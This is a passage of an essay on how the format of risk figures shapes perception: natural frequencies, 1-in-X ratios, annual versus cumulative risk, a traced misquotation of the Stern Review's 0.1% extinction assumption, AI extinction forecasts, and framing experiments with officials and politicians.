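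Natural frequencies may help patients less. Pighin, Gonzalez and colleagues argue in *Natural Frequencies Do Not Foster Public Understanding of Medical Test Results* that the format helps at most a fifth of patients and health service users. They repeated the one study that had reported a substantial benefit and attributed its result to how the researchers had scored the answers. Their title is stronger than the evidence supports, since a fifth is about the size of the gain in the 2017 meta-analysis. That gain is worthwhile because it takes only a rewritten sentence, but anyone who needs readers to know the answer should print "7.8%" as well as the counts.

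Weber and colleagues studied why so many people still fail to solve problems given in natural frequencies. They wrote questions that could be answered in either format and asked participants to show their working. Many converted the frequencies into probabilities and then got stuck in the harder calculation. The researchers suspect schooling is the cause, because German pupils spend years learning to solve such problems with probabilities and may not regard counting as proper mathematics.

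### A single risk

A reader told "your risk of a stroke is 10%" has no other probabilities to combine it with, so the reason natural frequencies help with test results doesn't apply. In *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1*, Ancker, Benda and colleagues (2025) reserve the term "natural frequencies" for sets of counts taken from one group, and call "10 in 100" on its own a simple frequency. Other writers call both "natural frequencies", which makes it easy to cite results about mammograms in support of advice about single risks.

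Ancker and colleagues found that neither frequencies nor percentages were consistently better when people had to find or remember a single figure. In one experiment, readers of a table of drug facts picked out percentages more successfully than rates per 1,000. Of two other experiments on pairs of figures, one slightly favoured rates and the other percentages.

Summaries of medical research for the general public provide a more realistic test. *The effectiveness and acceptability of evidence synthesis summary formats* reports that Cochrane's standards for these summaries recommend natural frequencies, but it also cites a 2020 study by Buljan and colleagues that found no benefit. In that study, *Framing the numerical findings of Cochrane plain language summaries*, students and patients in Croatia each read two summaries. One gave a treatment's success rate as "4 out of 10 people" and the other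 gave it as "40%", and each gave the side effects in the opposite format. Readers understood both summaries about equally well.

A risk probably seems modestly larger when stated as a frequency than as a percentage, although the evidence is mixed. Ancker, Benda and colleagues (2025), in *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, found five usable comparisons between percentages and rates such as "10 in 100", and the perceived probability did not differ significantly in any of them. However, their search stopped in 2020, and newer experiments have found differences. In *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* (2021), people rated a risk 11 points higher when it appeared as "x in 100" than when it appeared as a percentage, and 13 points higher when it appeared as "x in 1,000". In *Effects of likelihood framing on side effect expectations and nocebo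 side effects* (2026), side effects seemed more likely when stated as frequencies than as percentages in three of four scenarios.

### Why a count can frighten

The best-known demonstration comes from *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication* (Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor, 2000), and *Affect and Deliberation* (Peters, 2020) gives the materials. Forensic clinicians imagined supervising a hospital where a psychiatric patient called James Jones had spent several weeks and been assessed by a psychologist they respected. One group read that patients similar to Jones had an estimated 20% probability of committing violence in the first several months after discharge. The other read that an estimated 20 of every 100 such patients would do so.

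Among clinicians who read "20%", 21.3% refused to discharge a man from hospital, compared with 40.6% of those who read "20 of 100". The change of wording nearly doubled the refusal rate, even though these clinicians assessed dangerousness for a living.

Before answering a question of this kind, participants wrote down what came to mind. With a risk of "10%", one wrote that very few people are violent, and another that the patient probably wouldn't hurt anyone. With "1 out of 10", they wrote about some guy going crazy and killing people, or pointed out that Jones could be the one. Slovic and colleagues attribute the difference to the more frightening images that the frequency evoked. A missing reference class can't explain it, because both versions refer to patients similar to Jones. But the frequency version describes 20 people who commit violence, whereas the percentage version gives a chance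 of violence for patients who may all turn out to be harmless.

As with relative and absolute reductions, the shares alone don't show which group judged better. Perhaps the percentage group failed to imagine what a 20% chance of violence means for a possible victim. The experiment also helps explain why the five comparisons in Ancker's review found no difference. Those comparisons measured how likely an event seemed, not how people felt about it. A clinician can consider violence equally likely under both wordings but find it harder to dismiss under one of them.

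The same article reports a mail survey whose result seems to point the opposite way. In it, 409 members of a professional body for forensic psychiatry, 28% of those approached, read case summaries and estimated each patient's chance of harming someone. Clinicians who answered on a frequency scale gave lower estimates, on average, than those who answered on a probability scale. But at any given estimate, the frequency group judged the patient to be more dangerous. A frequency format can therefore lower experts' estimates while making any given estimate more alarming. This matters for surveys about AI, including one that asked for the risk of extinction as 1 in X, because the formats of the question and the headline may bias the outcome in different directions.

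### Denominator neglect and the 1-in-X effect

One reason a count might exaggerate a risk is denominator neglect, the tendency to notice the number of cases and pay too little attention to the size of the group. *The affect heuristic*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes an experiment in which people chose which of two bowls to draw from, hoping to get a red bean. They tended to prefer a bowl with 7 red beans in 100 to one with 1 in 10, although this lowered their chance of success from 10% to 7%.

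Denominator neglect is easier to show with bowls of beans than with risk statements. If it affects how people read about risks, "100 in 1,000" should seem larger than "10 in 100". The COVID-19 experiments found a difference of only two points in that direction. Ancker and colleagues reviewed nine findings on changing the denominator and judged them too inconsistent to support a conclusion.

The evidence for the 1-in-X effect is better. *The 1-in-X Effect on the Subjective Assessment of Medical Probabilities*, by Pighin, Savadori and colleagues, reports seven experiments comparing ratios such as "1 in 200" with equivalent rates such as "5 in 1,000". The same risk seemed larger when it was written as "1 in X". Denominator neglect predicts the opposite, because someone who attended only to the numerators would find 5 more alarming than 1.

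Sirota, Juanchich and colleagues (2014), in *Decisive Evidence on a Smaller-Than-You-Think Phenomenon*, tried to replicate the effect five times, and three attempts found no statistically significant difference. When they pooled their results with the original ones, 11 comparisons with 1,131 participants in all, they still found a clear effect of 0.42 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.54). Someone who reads "1 in 12" would, on average, rate the risk higher than about 66% of those who read "10 in 120". Being good with numbers did not protect participants from the effect. The three failed replications are weak evidence against it, because the pooled comparisons had about 100 participants each, and a study of that size, split evenly between two formats, would miss an effect of 0.42 more than 40% of the time.

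Ancker and colleagues count 16 findings that show the effect, some only under certain conditions, and six that don't, several of them Sirota's. They call the evidence strong. In the COVID-19 experiments, the "1 in x" format produced by far the largest gap, with risks seeming 30 points higher than when they were given as percentages.

It is less certain whether the effect changes decisions. Two of the three findings in Ancker's review show stronger intentions to act. Sirota and Juanchich (2019), in *Ratio format shapes health decisions*, found that the format influenced hypothetical health decisions by making the risk seem more probable, and argued that even a small influence matters because doctors use such ratios often. But Pighin (2023) reports that the effect on choices disappeared when the two options differed more in expected value (each outcome's worth multiplied by its probability).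 The format may therefore matter mainly when the options are close in value.

Researchers have not settled on what causes the 1-in-X effect. In experiments with about 125 people each, *Understanding the 1-in-X format effect in risk communication* (Savadori and Pighin, 2025) found that people could picture a 1-in-X ratio more easily than an equivalent ratio, but that ratios with a numerator of three had no such advantage. *Numerical format and public perception of foreign immigration growth rates* offers an emotional explanation, that people sympathise more easily with a single person than with a group. Either explanation would fit the clinician who thought that Jones could be the one in ten.

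### One in ten of what?

A probability of a single event can also mislead because it doesn't indicate what is being counted. In 2005 Gigerenzer and colleagues published a survey that asked people in five cities what a "30% chance of rain tomorrow" means. To a meteorologist, it means that rain falls on 3 of every 10 days with conditions like tomorrow's. New York was the only city where most people chose that answer. In Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin and Milan, the most common answer was that it would rain for 30% of the time, and some people thought it would rain over 30% of the area. They all understood "30%", but some applied it to days and others to hours or places.

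Naming the reference class solves this problem for ordinary risks. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes* recommends "every year 10% of those with pre-diabetes will develop diabetes" over "the chance of developing diabetes is 10%". A percentage is as clear as a frequency once the sentence names the group and the period, so this recommendation doesn't favor frequencies over percentages.

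Even then, somebody has to choose the reference class. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, discusses Angelina Jolie, whose doctors put her risk of breast cancer at 87%, presumably from data on women with the same genetic mutation. Another doctor might have also grouped her by age or family history and got a different number. Each number would be correct for its own group. Höltgen concludes that every probability, even one for a die, depends on what the person making the prediction chooses to consider.

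The doctors could choose among groups of women, but for a catastrophe that could happen only once, such as human extinction from AI, every available reference class is an analogy. A forecaster who groups superintelligence with past technologies will get a figure near zero, since none of them has wiped out humanity. One who groups it with the arrival of a more capable species in another species' territory will probably get a much higher figure. The two disagree mostly about which comparison is apt, and more data on technologies or species wouldn't settle that.

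So what could the "10" in "1 in 10" count when there is only one world? One answer is forecasts. If someone gives a 10% probability to each of 50 unrelated events and about five of them happen, then "1 in 10" describes how often their forecasts at that level come true. Höltgen calls a set of predictions calibrated when their sum equals the number of events that occur:

*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ = *y*₁ + *y*₂ + … + *y*ₙ,

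where each *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. This gives meaning to a single forecast without requiring the event to repeat, and it allows a forecaster's record on other questions to count as evidence.

The answer works less well for extinction. Höltgen points out that calibration is useful only across events we care about equally, because it concerns how many of them will happen, not which ones. A forecaster could be calibrated over 49 elections and one extinction and still be badly wrong about the extinction. If extinction instead forms a set of its own, the equation reduces to *p* = *y*, and only a forecast of 0% or 100% can satisfy it. A good record is a reason to take a forecaster seriously, but their 10% for extinction is still not a measured frequency.

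Another answer is to count imaginary futures, as in "Of 100 possible futures, AI kills everyone in 10." Imaginary cases are legitimate because the 10,000 women in the screening problem are usually imaginary too, and Weber and colleagues accept expected counts as natural frequencies alongside counts from real samples. Counting futures can also show how the parts of a forecast combine. Suppose two forecasters both estimate a 10% chance of extinction from AI, but one gives superintelligence a 50% chance and the other treats it as certain. The first sees extinction in 10 of the 50 futures that contain superintelligence, and the second sees it in 10 of 100. Once someone builds superintelligence, the first forecaster should raise the estimate to 20%, while the second should stay at 10%.

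However, a serious drawback of imagined futures is that nobody can check them, whereas the expected counts of women can be checked against hospital records. "10 of 100 futures" may sound like the output of a simulation when it is only the forecaster's degree of belief multiplied by 100. The James Jones experiment also suggests that this wording would alarm people more than "10%" does, though whether that would be an overreaction is unclear for the same reason as with the clinicians. Imagined futures are therefore more useful for explaining how the parts of a forecast fit together, or how it should change with new evidence, than for announcing it. A forecaster who uses them should say plainly that the counts express a personal judgment.

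### Matching the format to the task

Natural frequencies are the best choice when readers have to update a probability on new evidence. AI companies face problems with the same structure as the mammogram problem. Suppose that 10 of every 100,000 actions by a coding agent are harmful, and a monitor flags 9 of those 10, along with 1,000 of the 99,990 harmless ones. Only 9 of its 1,009 alarms, fewer than 1%, are real. Few readers would work out that proportion from the description "catches 90% of harmful actions, with a false alarm rate of 1%", even though the description is accurate.

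When readers compare risks, consistency matters more than the choice between percentages and frequencies. Ancker and colleagues found moderate to strong evidence that people calculate better with rates when the denominators match. Readers have to convert "1 in 250" and "1 in 400" before they can see how much larger the first is, but they can compare "4 in 1,000" with "2.5 in 1,000", or 0.4% with 0.25%, directly. Mixing formats is worse, because a risk written as "1 in 250" may seem larger than an identical one written as "0.4%".

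A single very small probability is the hardest case. A percentage such as 0.0003% is mostly zeros, and people remembered percentages less well with each digit after the decimal point, up to three, in a large experiment that Ancker and colleagues rate as highly credible. "1 in 333,000" is compact but has a numerator of one. "3 in a million" avoids both problems and is easy to compare with other risks per million, so it is probably the best of the three, ideally with the percentage in brackets.

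That recommendation extrapolates a long way from the experiments. The COVID-19 study covered risks from 0.01% to 20%, and the 1-in-X effect seemed to weaken as the risk fell towards 0.1%, so "1 in 333,000" may exaggerate the risk less than "1 in 12" does. The 2026 study of side effects included risks of 0.1% and 0.01%, but participants could answer only in whole percentages. Someone who correctly understood a risk of 0.01% had to choose between 0% and 1%, which is a hundred times too high.

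## How does the period covered change how large a risk looks?

A 0.1% risk of some disaster each year is equivalent to a 9.5% risk over a century if the yearly risk never changes, but people tend to react more strongly to the figure for the longer period. For AI, assuming a constant yearly risk can also make a figure converted from one period to another wrong by a factor of hundreds.

### From one year to many

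The method that turned Hubinger's 10% over a decade into a yearly figure works for any period. If the annual risk *r* stays constant, the chance of getting through *n* years unharmed is (1 − *r*)^*n*, and the cumulative risk is what remains:

1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*.

An event with a 0.1% chance of happening in any year has about a 9.5% chance of happening at least once in 100 years (1 − 0.999^100). A flood with a 1% chance of happening in any year, which engineers call a 100-year flood, has a 26% chance of happening at least once during a 30-year mortgage. Over 100 years the chance is 63%, whereas multiplying 1% by 100 would give 100%.

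If the risk differs from year to year, each year needs its own term:

1 − (1 − *r*₁)(1 − *r*₂) … (1 − *r*ₙ).

Yearly risks can be combined into a total for the whole period, but the total doesn't show how the risk is spread across the years. A 10% risk over a decade could mean the same risk every year, or no risk for nine years and 10% in the last.

The yearly risk can also fall without anything becoming safer. Suppose 7% of couples who rely on a contraceptive conceive in the first year. At a constant rate, 52% would conceive within ten years. But couples who use it carelessly tend to conceive early, and the careful couples who remain have a lower yearly risk, so the actual ten-year figure would be lower.

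Uncertainty about a single risk has a similar effect. Someone who thinks the annual risk of extinction is equally likely to be 0.2% or zero would put next year's risk at 0.1%. The longer humanity survives, the more likely zero becomes. Over a century this person's cumulative risk is 9.1%, close to the 9.5% of someone who is certain the annual risk is 0.1%. Over 10,000 years it is 50%, while the other person's exceeds 99.99%.

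### Seat belts and floods

In the 1970s most motorists knew that seat belts worked, but few wore them. In *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage* (1978), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein suggested that drivers were thinking about one trip at a time. By their estimate, about 1 in 3.5 million trips in the United States ended in a fatal accident and 1 in 100,000 in a disabling injury. The average American made about 800 car trips a year, or 40,000 in fifty years of driving. Over that many trips, the chance of a fatal accident is about 1%, and the chance of at least one disabling injury is about 33%.

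The researchers recruited 79 people, mostly students, through the University of Oregon newspaper and randomly gave them the probabilities for either a single trip or a lifetime of 40,000 trips. About 10% of the single-trip group thought the information would change how often they wore a seat belt, while 39% of the lifetime group expected to wear one more often. In the single-trip group, 54% supported a law requiring seat belts or air bags, compared with 78% in the lifetime group.

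However, the experiment changed more than the period. The single-trip group also read that wearing belts was "just not necessary", while the lifetime group read that it was "quite important". These arguments may explain some of the difference, but the design can't show how much. The sample was also small, so the 24-point gap in support for the law has a rough 95% interval of 4 to 44 points. The researchers didn't observe whether anyone buckled up afterwards, and they doubted that the new attitude would last through years of safe trips.

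Slovic and colleagues' explanation is that people can worry about only so many things and ignore risks that seem close to zero. In their earlier experiment, people managed an imaginary farm and could insure it against several hazards. The expected loss (the probability multiplied by the size of the loss) was the same for each hazard. Yet 73% of participants insured against a small loss that had a 25% chance of happening, and only 33% insured against losing the farm, which had a 0.2% chance. Stating a risk over a longer period may make it seem large enough for people to pay attention. Slovic and colleagues report that doing so also persuaded people in the laboratory to insure against rare threats.

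The lifetime figure doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions. Over 40,000 trips a seat belt is far more likely to prove useful, but the driver also has to fasten it 40,000 times, so the balance of effort and benefit is the same as for one trip. Someone who changes their mind after reading the lifetime figure was therefore either dismissing the single-trip risk before or is overlooking the lifetime of effort now. An air bag is different because the owner pays for it once and it works on every trip, so its price should be compared with the risk over the life of the car.

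Other considerations may influence people more than either figure. Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, argues in *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events* (2016) that people started wearing seat belts mainly to avoid tickets and to set an example for their children, who had been taught at school to make a fuss about seat belts.

Experiments on floods avoid the problem of the added arguments. Carmen Keller, Michael Siegrist and Heinz Gutscher reported in 2006 that people perceived more danger when they read the flood risk for a longer period, such as 30 years, than for one year. Readers could have calculated either figure from the other, but many people are bad at this. *Narrative visualizations*, a 2025 article on displaying such risks, says that people underestimate cumulative risks on average. That average may conceal two groups. The article cites flood research by De La Maza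 and colleagues in which many people severely underestimated the cumulative risk and others slightly overestimated it. A campaign that only tried to raise everyone's estimate would make the second group's estimates less accurate.

It therefore makes sense to do the calculation for the reader. *Effects of Probabilistic Risk Situation Awareness Tool (RSAT)*, a study of decisions about hazardous weather in aviation, recommends this even for professionals, who know that forecasts are uncertain but don't allow for it properly. However, *Narrative visualizations* warns that people can find an accumulated risk so implausible that they distrust the data, which is a reason to also show how the total builds up.

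### Stating the period

Medical researchers treat the period as part of the risk. *Adherence of Internet-Based Cancer Risk Assessment Tools to Best Practices* gives the example of a 7% risk of breast cancer, which is high if it covers the next five years and low if it covers a lifetime. The length of a "lifetime" period also depends on the person's age. *Time matters*, an article on heart disease, points out that a risk "by age 90" covers fifty years for a 40-year-old and ten for an 80-year-old.

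One answer is to give the risk over several periods. *Design of the BRISC study* cites research in which women preferred to see their breast cancer risk over 10 years, 20 years and a lifetime rather than over a single period. But people may not understand all the figures they are given. In interviews for *Using patient perspectives to inform communication training materials for health care professionals*, a 38-year-old woman with a mutation that raises the risk of cancer remembered that her lifetime risk was 65%. Her clinicians had also told her the yearly figures, but these confused her. "I know it's cumulative, but it doesn't really mean anything to me," she said.

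*Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes* lists several ways to describe risk over time, including the chance of an outcome at one or more future dates and the cumulative chance over a lifetime. It also lists a rate of occurrence, but only for outcomes whose rate is likely to stay constant.

### How an assumption became an estimate

On 29 April 2016, The Atlantic reported that human extinction was over five times likelier than a car crash to kill a typical person. The claim assumed a 0.1% annual risk of human extinction, a figure nobody had estimated.

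The number came from the Stern Review, a 2006 British government report on the economics of climate change. The review assumed a 0.1% annual risk that future generations would not exist, because its economic model had to allow for that possibility. According to Sandman, a 2016 report by the Global Priorities Project, a research group, said that the review had "suggested" a 0.1% annual chance of extinction. In large type on a page of its own, the report then called the figure an "estimate" and made the comparison with car crashes. Robinson Meyer based his Atlantic article on it.

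The number changed further as others repeated it. By 1 May, Slashdot's *Global Catastrophe, Even Human Extinction, Isn't All That Unlikely* had attributed it to the Global Challenges Foundation and described it as the risk of extinction from climate change or accidental nuclear war. It also gave the century figure of 9.5%. Three days later in Fortune, Geier (2016), in *Don't Worry About Car Crashes*, attributed the 0.1% risk to the Stern Review and said that "annualized" it came to 9.5% over the next century, although annualising a risk means turning a longer-term figure into a yearly one. Geier also converted a lifetime risk of dying in a car crash of 1 in 120 to 1.2%, when it is about 0.8%.

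After a critic on Tumblr traced the number to its source, the Global Priorities Project published an erratum that accepted the critic's main point. The Atlantic revised its article and added a note saying it had presented a modelling assumption "as a vetted scholarly estimate". Sandman points out that the note makes a new mistake by giving the assumption as a ".01 chance" per year, which is ten times too high. But in July an article on the website of the IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, again used the Stern figure to argue that extinction was more likely than a fatal car crash, and Fortune's article was still online without a correction in 2026.

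*Atrocious Math Mars Atlantic "Mass Extinction" Article* (2016) raised a different objection, that such comparisons set a century of extinction risk against the rest of one person's life, which averages 43 years for Americans. The objection is correct, but mixing the periods matters less than the invented extinction risk of 0.1% a year, which undermines the comparison entirely. The annual risk of dying in a car crash was 1 in 9,395, or about 0.011%. If the extinction risk really were 0.1% a year, it would be about nine times the car-crash risk, whether both were measured over one year, 43 years or 79 years. Comparing 100 years of extinction risk with 43 years of driving would raise the ratio to about 21.

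Extending the figure to a century added no evidence, but it may have made the assumption harder to recognise. Readers can see that someone chose the round number in "Suppose the risk is 0.1% a year", but "9.5% in the next century" looks like the result of an analysis. It also depends on the risk staying the same for a hundred years. Sandman gives another example of assumptions mistaken for a finding. In 2004 an economist at the US Centers for Disease Control ran a set of assumptions about a flu pandemic through a program, and the media reported the result of 2 to 7.4 million deaths as the agency's prediction.

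### Yearly figures from AI forecasts

AI forecasts usually give the total risk by a certain date, so readers may be tempted to convert them to a yearly rate. The most detailed set comes from a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament of experts and superforecasters, who are people with a strong measured record of accuracy on short-run questions. Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, gives the median forecasts of 29 AI experts and 88 superforecasters for the chance that AI causes human extinction or reduces the population below 5,000. The last two columns of the table show the average annual risk that these medians imply between each date and the one before it, if humanity survives to the earlier date.

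| By | AI experts, cumulative | Superforecasters, cumulative | AI experts, per million per year | Superforecasters, per million per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.02% | 0.0001% | 25 | 0.125 |
| 2050 | 1.1% | 0.03% | 540 | 15 |
| 2100 | 3% | 0.38% | 390 | 70 |

The experts' implied annual risk peaks between 2030 and 2050, then falls to about 16 times its pre-2030 level. The superforecasters' implied annual risk keeps rising, to about 560 times its starting level.

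A single annual figure would hide all of this. Spreading the experts' 3% evenly over the 78 years to 2100 gives about 0.04% a year, or 0.3% by 2030, which is about 16 times what they forecast. The same method overstates the superforecasters' 2030 forecast by a factor of about 390. Projecting the 2030 forecasts forward at a constant rate understates the 2100 risks by similar factors.

Even the rates in the table are approximate. The forecaster with the median answer may not be the same for 2030 and 2100, so the rates calculated from those medians may not match any one person's views. The superforecasters' 0.0001% is also exactly one in a million, which suggests it is more a round number for "almost impossible" than a precise judgment.

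A follow-up survey helps explain why the estimates change so much. Participants were asked to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, had arrived by 2070. Under that assumption, the median superforecaster among those who replied gave a 1% chance of human extinction by 2100, compared with 0.225% for extinction caused by AI without the assumption. The experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. The comparison is imperfect because the follow-up question was not limited to extinction caused by AI. Still, both groups seem to have linked the danger more to the arrival of AGI than to the passing of time. For the period to 2200, the experts' figure rose only to 7%, while the superforecasters' rose to 3%. The experts apparently expected most of the danger fairly soon after AGI arrives, while the superforecasters expected more of it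 later.

The period also affects how far apart the experts and superforecasters seem. The experts' median was 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030 but only 8 times for 2100. In percentage points, the gap grew from 0.02 to 2.6. The disagreement therefore seems to shrink with time if it is reported as a ratio, but to grow if it is reported as a difference.

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that the people most convinced of the danger from AI made especially extreme long-range forecasts but not short-range ones. They suggest that these forecasters were looking for evidence to confirm their views, and felt freer to do so when events would not soon prove them wrong. That is possible, but the same pattern would appear if the forecasters sincerely expected dangerous AI to take decades, and the forecasts alone aren't enough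 to tell the two explanations apart.

All these figures date from 2022. The forecasters made their last updates on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Hubinger's September 2026 estimate of more than 10% within a decade is at least nine times the experts' median for 2050, even though it covers a period that ends 14 years earlier. But he is one researcher at an AI company, so his estimate doesn't show how much the experts' median has changed since 2022.

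Periods such as "within a decade" can be misread when people repeat them later. In a speech that the Australian Treasury (2026) published in May, a minister cited the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 1 in 6 chance of extinction "over the coming century". Ord published the estimate in 2020, and Hadshar gives its end date as 2120, but a listener in 2026 would naturally assume 2126. Saying "by 2120" would have prevented that misunderstanding. The speech also defined extinction as the complete loss of the human species, while Ord's estimate is for existential catastrophe from all causes. He defines that as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which people could survive.

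### When a yearly figure means something

A yearly figure for extinction risk sometimes has a sound basis. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years to limit the risk from natural causes such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. At an annual risk of 1 in 87,000, the chance of surviving that long would be about 10%. At 1 in 14,000, it would be less than one in a million. They conclude that the true risk is probably below 1 in 87,000 and almost certainly below 1 in 14,000. The argument works because natural hazards have been much the same throughout that time. They say it does not set a similar limit on risks our ancestors did not face, such as nuclear war.

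Nuclear regulators state safety goals per reactor-year, meaning one reactor operating for one year. For each reactor-year, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses benchmarks of at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of severe core damage and a 1 in 100,000 chance of a large early release of radioactivity. The risk looks larger for a whole industry over decades. If 100 reactors each just met the core-damage benchmark, the chance of at least one such accident in 40 years would be about 33%, assuming accidents at different reactors are independent.

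The annual figure is useful because core damage has a technical definition, and engineers can estimate its probability by combining the failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies, which they know from years of operation. A reactor also changes slowly enough that last year's risk is a reasonable guide to next year's, although ageing parts and safety upgrades can change the risk.

Estimates of meltdown risk can also be checked against the operating record. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and the cores of five large ones have melted: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is about one meltdown per 4,000 reactor-years. Counting Fukushima as a single accident, because one tsunami disabled all three reactors, lowers the rate to about one per 6,700, with a 95% interval from roughly one per 2,300 to one per 32,000. People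 can reasonably disagree about which count to use and whether old Soviet reactors belong in the same reference class as new ones.

The risk of human extinction from AI can only be measured per year for the whole world, and AI systems change a great deal from one year to the next. A regulator could still set a limit of one chance in a million per year to state how much risk society should accept. However, operating experience would not show whether a company had met that limit, because a century without extinction would be almost as likely if the risk were ten or a hundred times higher.

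## Do officials and professionals respond to framing as patients do?

In medicine, expertise doesn't seem to protect people much from framing. Cochrane's reviewers found no overall difference between health professionals and consumers in how they responded to statistical formats. The reviewers also wanted to know how policymakers respond, but none of the 35 studies they included involved any. The evidence on officials comes from a handful of other experiments, and in most of them officials shifted in the same direction as everyone else.

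### Health authority members

In the experiment closest to the medical ones, Fahey, Griffiths and Peters (1995, BMJ) posted a questionnaire to 182 members of 13 English health authorities and similar bodies. Respondents rated how willing they were to fund a mammography programme and a cardiac rehabilitation programme. The researchers presented each programme's results in four formats based on the same evidence: relative risk reduction, absolute risk reduction, number needed to treat and the proportion of patients who stayed free of the event. For both programmes, the relative risk reduction produced significantly higher scores than the other formats.

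The difference was larger for mammography, where the outcome is rarer. One would expect this if readers ignore the baseline or respond to the bigger number, because the gap between the relative and absolute figures widens as the baseline falls. Serious AI failures may also be rare, so relative claims about preventing them could be especially persuasive.

Cochrane's reviewers counted no policymaker studies, which is odd because their search ran to 2007 and Fahey's article appeared in 1995. They may have classed health authority members as health professionals, or excluded the study because of its design. A later review, *Do evidence summaries increase health policy‐makers' use of evidence from systematic reviews?*, defines health policymakers as people responsible for decisions about healthcare policies and programmes, including civil servants and health system managers. Fahey's participants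 fit that definition.

*The effectiveness of evidence summaries on health policymakers and health system managers*, another review, screened about 10,000 references and found only six randomised trials. In one, from 2011, American state legislators, their staff and senior administrators each received one of four briefs on mammography, which focused on either data or a story and used either state or local figures. This is emphasis framing, because the briefs differed in content, so the trial can't show how legislators react to the same figure in two formats.

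### Percentages and percentage points in local government

*What policymakers want* (Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos, 2026) reports a much larger experiment that did test formats. In November 2025, the researchers surveyed 1,713 employees of American cities and counties, most of them lower-level managers and frontline staff. Participants imagined advising a fictional city on how to reduce evictions, youth crime or staff burnout. Each person saw four tables, each comparing two programmes, and chose which to recommend, if either. The tables covered 15 features, such as cost, sample size and political support, which the researchers varied at random to measure the influence of each.

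Officials were 28 percentage points more likely to recommend a programme with a large effect than one with no effect, and no other feature had a third of that influence. They were also over 10 points more likely to recommend a programme with a large effect when the table gave the effect as a percentage change rather than in percentage points or standard deviations.

In the materials on evictions, officials first read that the city's eviction rate was 6% and that the standard deviation across similar cities was 3 percentage points. A large effect was half a standard deviation, or 1.5 percentage points, which is a quarter of the baseline. Officials gave more support when this reduction was described as "25% lower" than as "1.5 percentage points lower", even though they had the baseline they needed to convert one into the other. Many of the Brazilian dentists also failed to use a baseline they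 had been given.

The experiment doesn't show whether officials are more or less susceptible than patients, because no patients took part. The 10-point difference can't be fairly compared with the 20-point one in Carling's statin trial, since Carling's participants saw a single figure and the officials had 15 features to consider. Only 0.7% of the people the researchers emailed replied, and about half of the respondents had a postgraduate degree. Random assignment makes the comparison between formats sound for the people who answered, but the officials who didn't reply might have responded differently. The recommendations were also hypothetical.

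Other results from the same survey make the preference for percentage changes more worrying. Officials were only 2.2 points more likely to recommend a programme tested in a randomised experiment than one supported by a focus group, a difference that was not statistically significant. They also considered the evidence for a programme more rigorous when its effect was large, although the researchers had assigned effects and methods independently. If a percentage change makes an effect seem larger, it might also make weak evidence seem stronger, but Spohn and colleagues didn't test whether it does. The choice between presenting costs per participant, in total or as a ratio to benefits made little difference.

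None of these programmes involved AI. The results apply most directly to claims about safeguards, because an official who reads that a safeguard halves an AI system's failures is also comparing a rate with and without an intervention. They are a weaker guide to how officials would react to a standalone estimate, such as a 10% chance of extinction. Neither Fahey nor Spohn tested "1 in X" ratios or different time periods, so predictions about how those formats affect officials must rely on experiments with other groups.

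### Gains and losses among elected politicians

Only 2.5% of Spohn's participants held elected office. The best evidence on politicians comes from *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues, 2017), which used Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem in Belgium, Canada and Israel. Its supporting materials give figures for 154 members of parliament and 1,557 citizens. When the options were described in terms of lives saved, 41% of the politicians and 36% of the citizens chose the gamble over the safe programme. When they were described in terms of deaths, the shares were 80% and 71%.

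The change of wording therefore moved politicians by 39 points and citizens by 35. With so few politicians, a four-point difference could easily be due to chance, so the two groups were probably about equally susceptible. Sheffer and Loewen's *Accountability, Framing Effects, and Risk-Seeking by Elected Representatives* also found that describing outcomes as gains or losses altered the risk preferences of 440 local politicians in the United States.

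Sheffer and colleagues varied how strongly the scenario emphasised accountability. In the high-accountability version, 54% of politicians gambled, compared with 60% in the other, which is not a significant difference. Accountability might still make politicians less sensitive to the wording, which this comparison doesn't test.

In the disease problem, describing outcomes as deaths made politicians more willing to gamble, because the safe programme guaranteed 400 deaths and the gamble offered a chance of none. Nobody describes a pause in AI development as guaranteeing hundreds of deaths, so the experiment is not evidence that stressing the danger of extinction would make politicians more willing to risk it. It does show that politicians' choices can change when the same outcomes are described differently.

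### When a bigger effect barely registers

Officials can also respond too little to a figure. Toma and Bell (2022), in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers’ Sensitivity to Program Impact*, tested this with 191 US federal employees from 22 agencies. Most worked with evidence about programmes in their jobs, and the most common grade was the second highest on the 15-grade federal pay scale. Each person read descriptions of six hypothetical programmes and chose the highest cost at which they would support funding each one.

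The descriptions gave the number of people a programme reached, how long its effects lasted, and whether it changed the outcome that mattered or only a step towards it. The researchers combined these into a single measure of impact, person-years of benefit. They randomly varied the descriptions so that the strongest version of a programme had up to 1,000 times the impact of the weakest.

They then estimated the elasticity of the officials' valuations, which is roughly the percentage by which a valuation rises when impact rises by 1%. The officials' elasticity was 0.33, so they valued a programme with 1,000 times the impact only about ten times as highly (1,000^0.33 ≈ 10). A sample of 500 members of the public had an elasticity of 0.21, which implies a valuation only about four times as high. The officials were somewhat more sensitive to impact, but more than half of them were judging programmes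 tailored to their own agency's work.

An elasticity below 1 isn't necessarily a mistake. Budgets are limited, and an official may see some value in launching a programme however many people it reaches. However, two changes in presentation made officials considerably more sensitive to impact:

| | Elasticity | Valuation of a programme with 1,000 times the impact |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | 0.33 | about 10 times as high |
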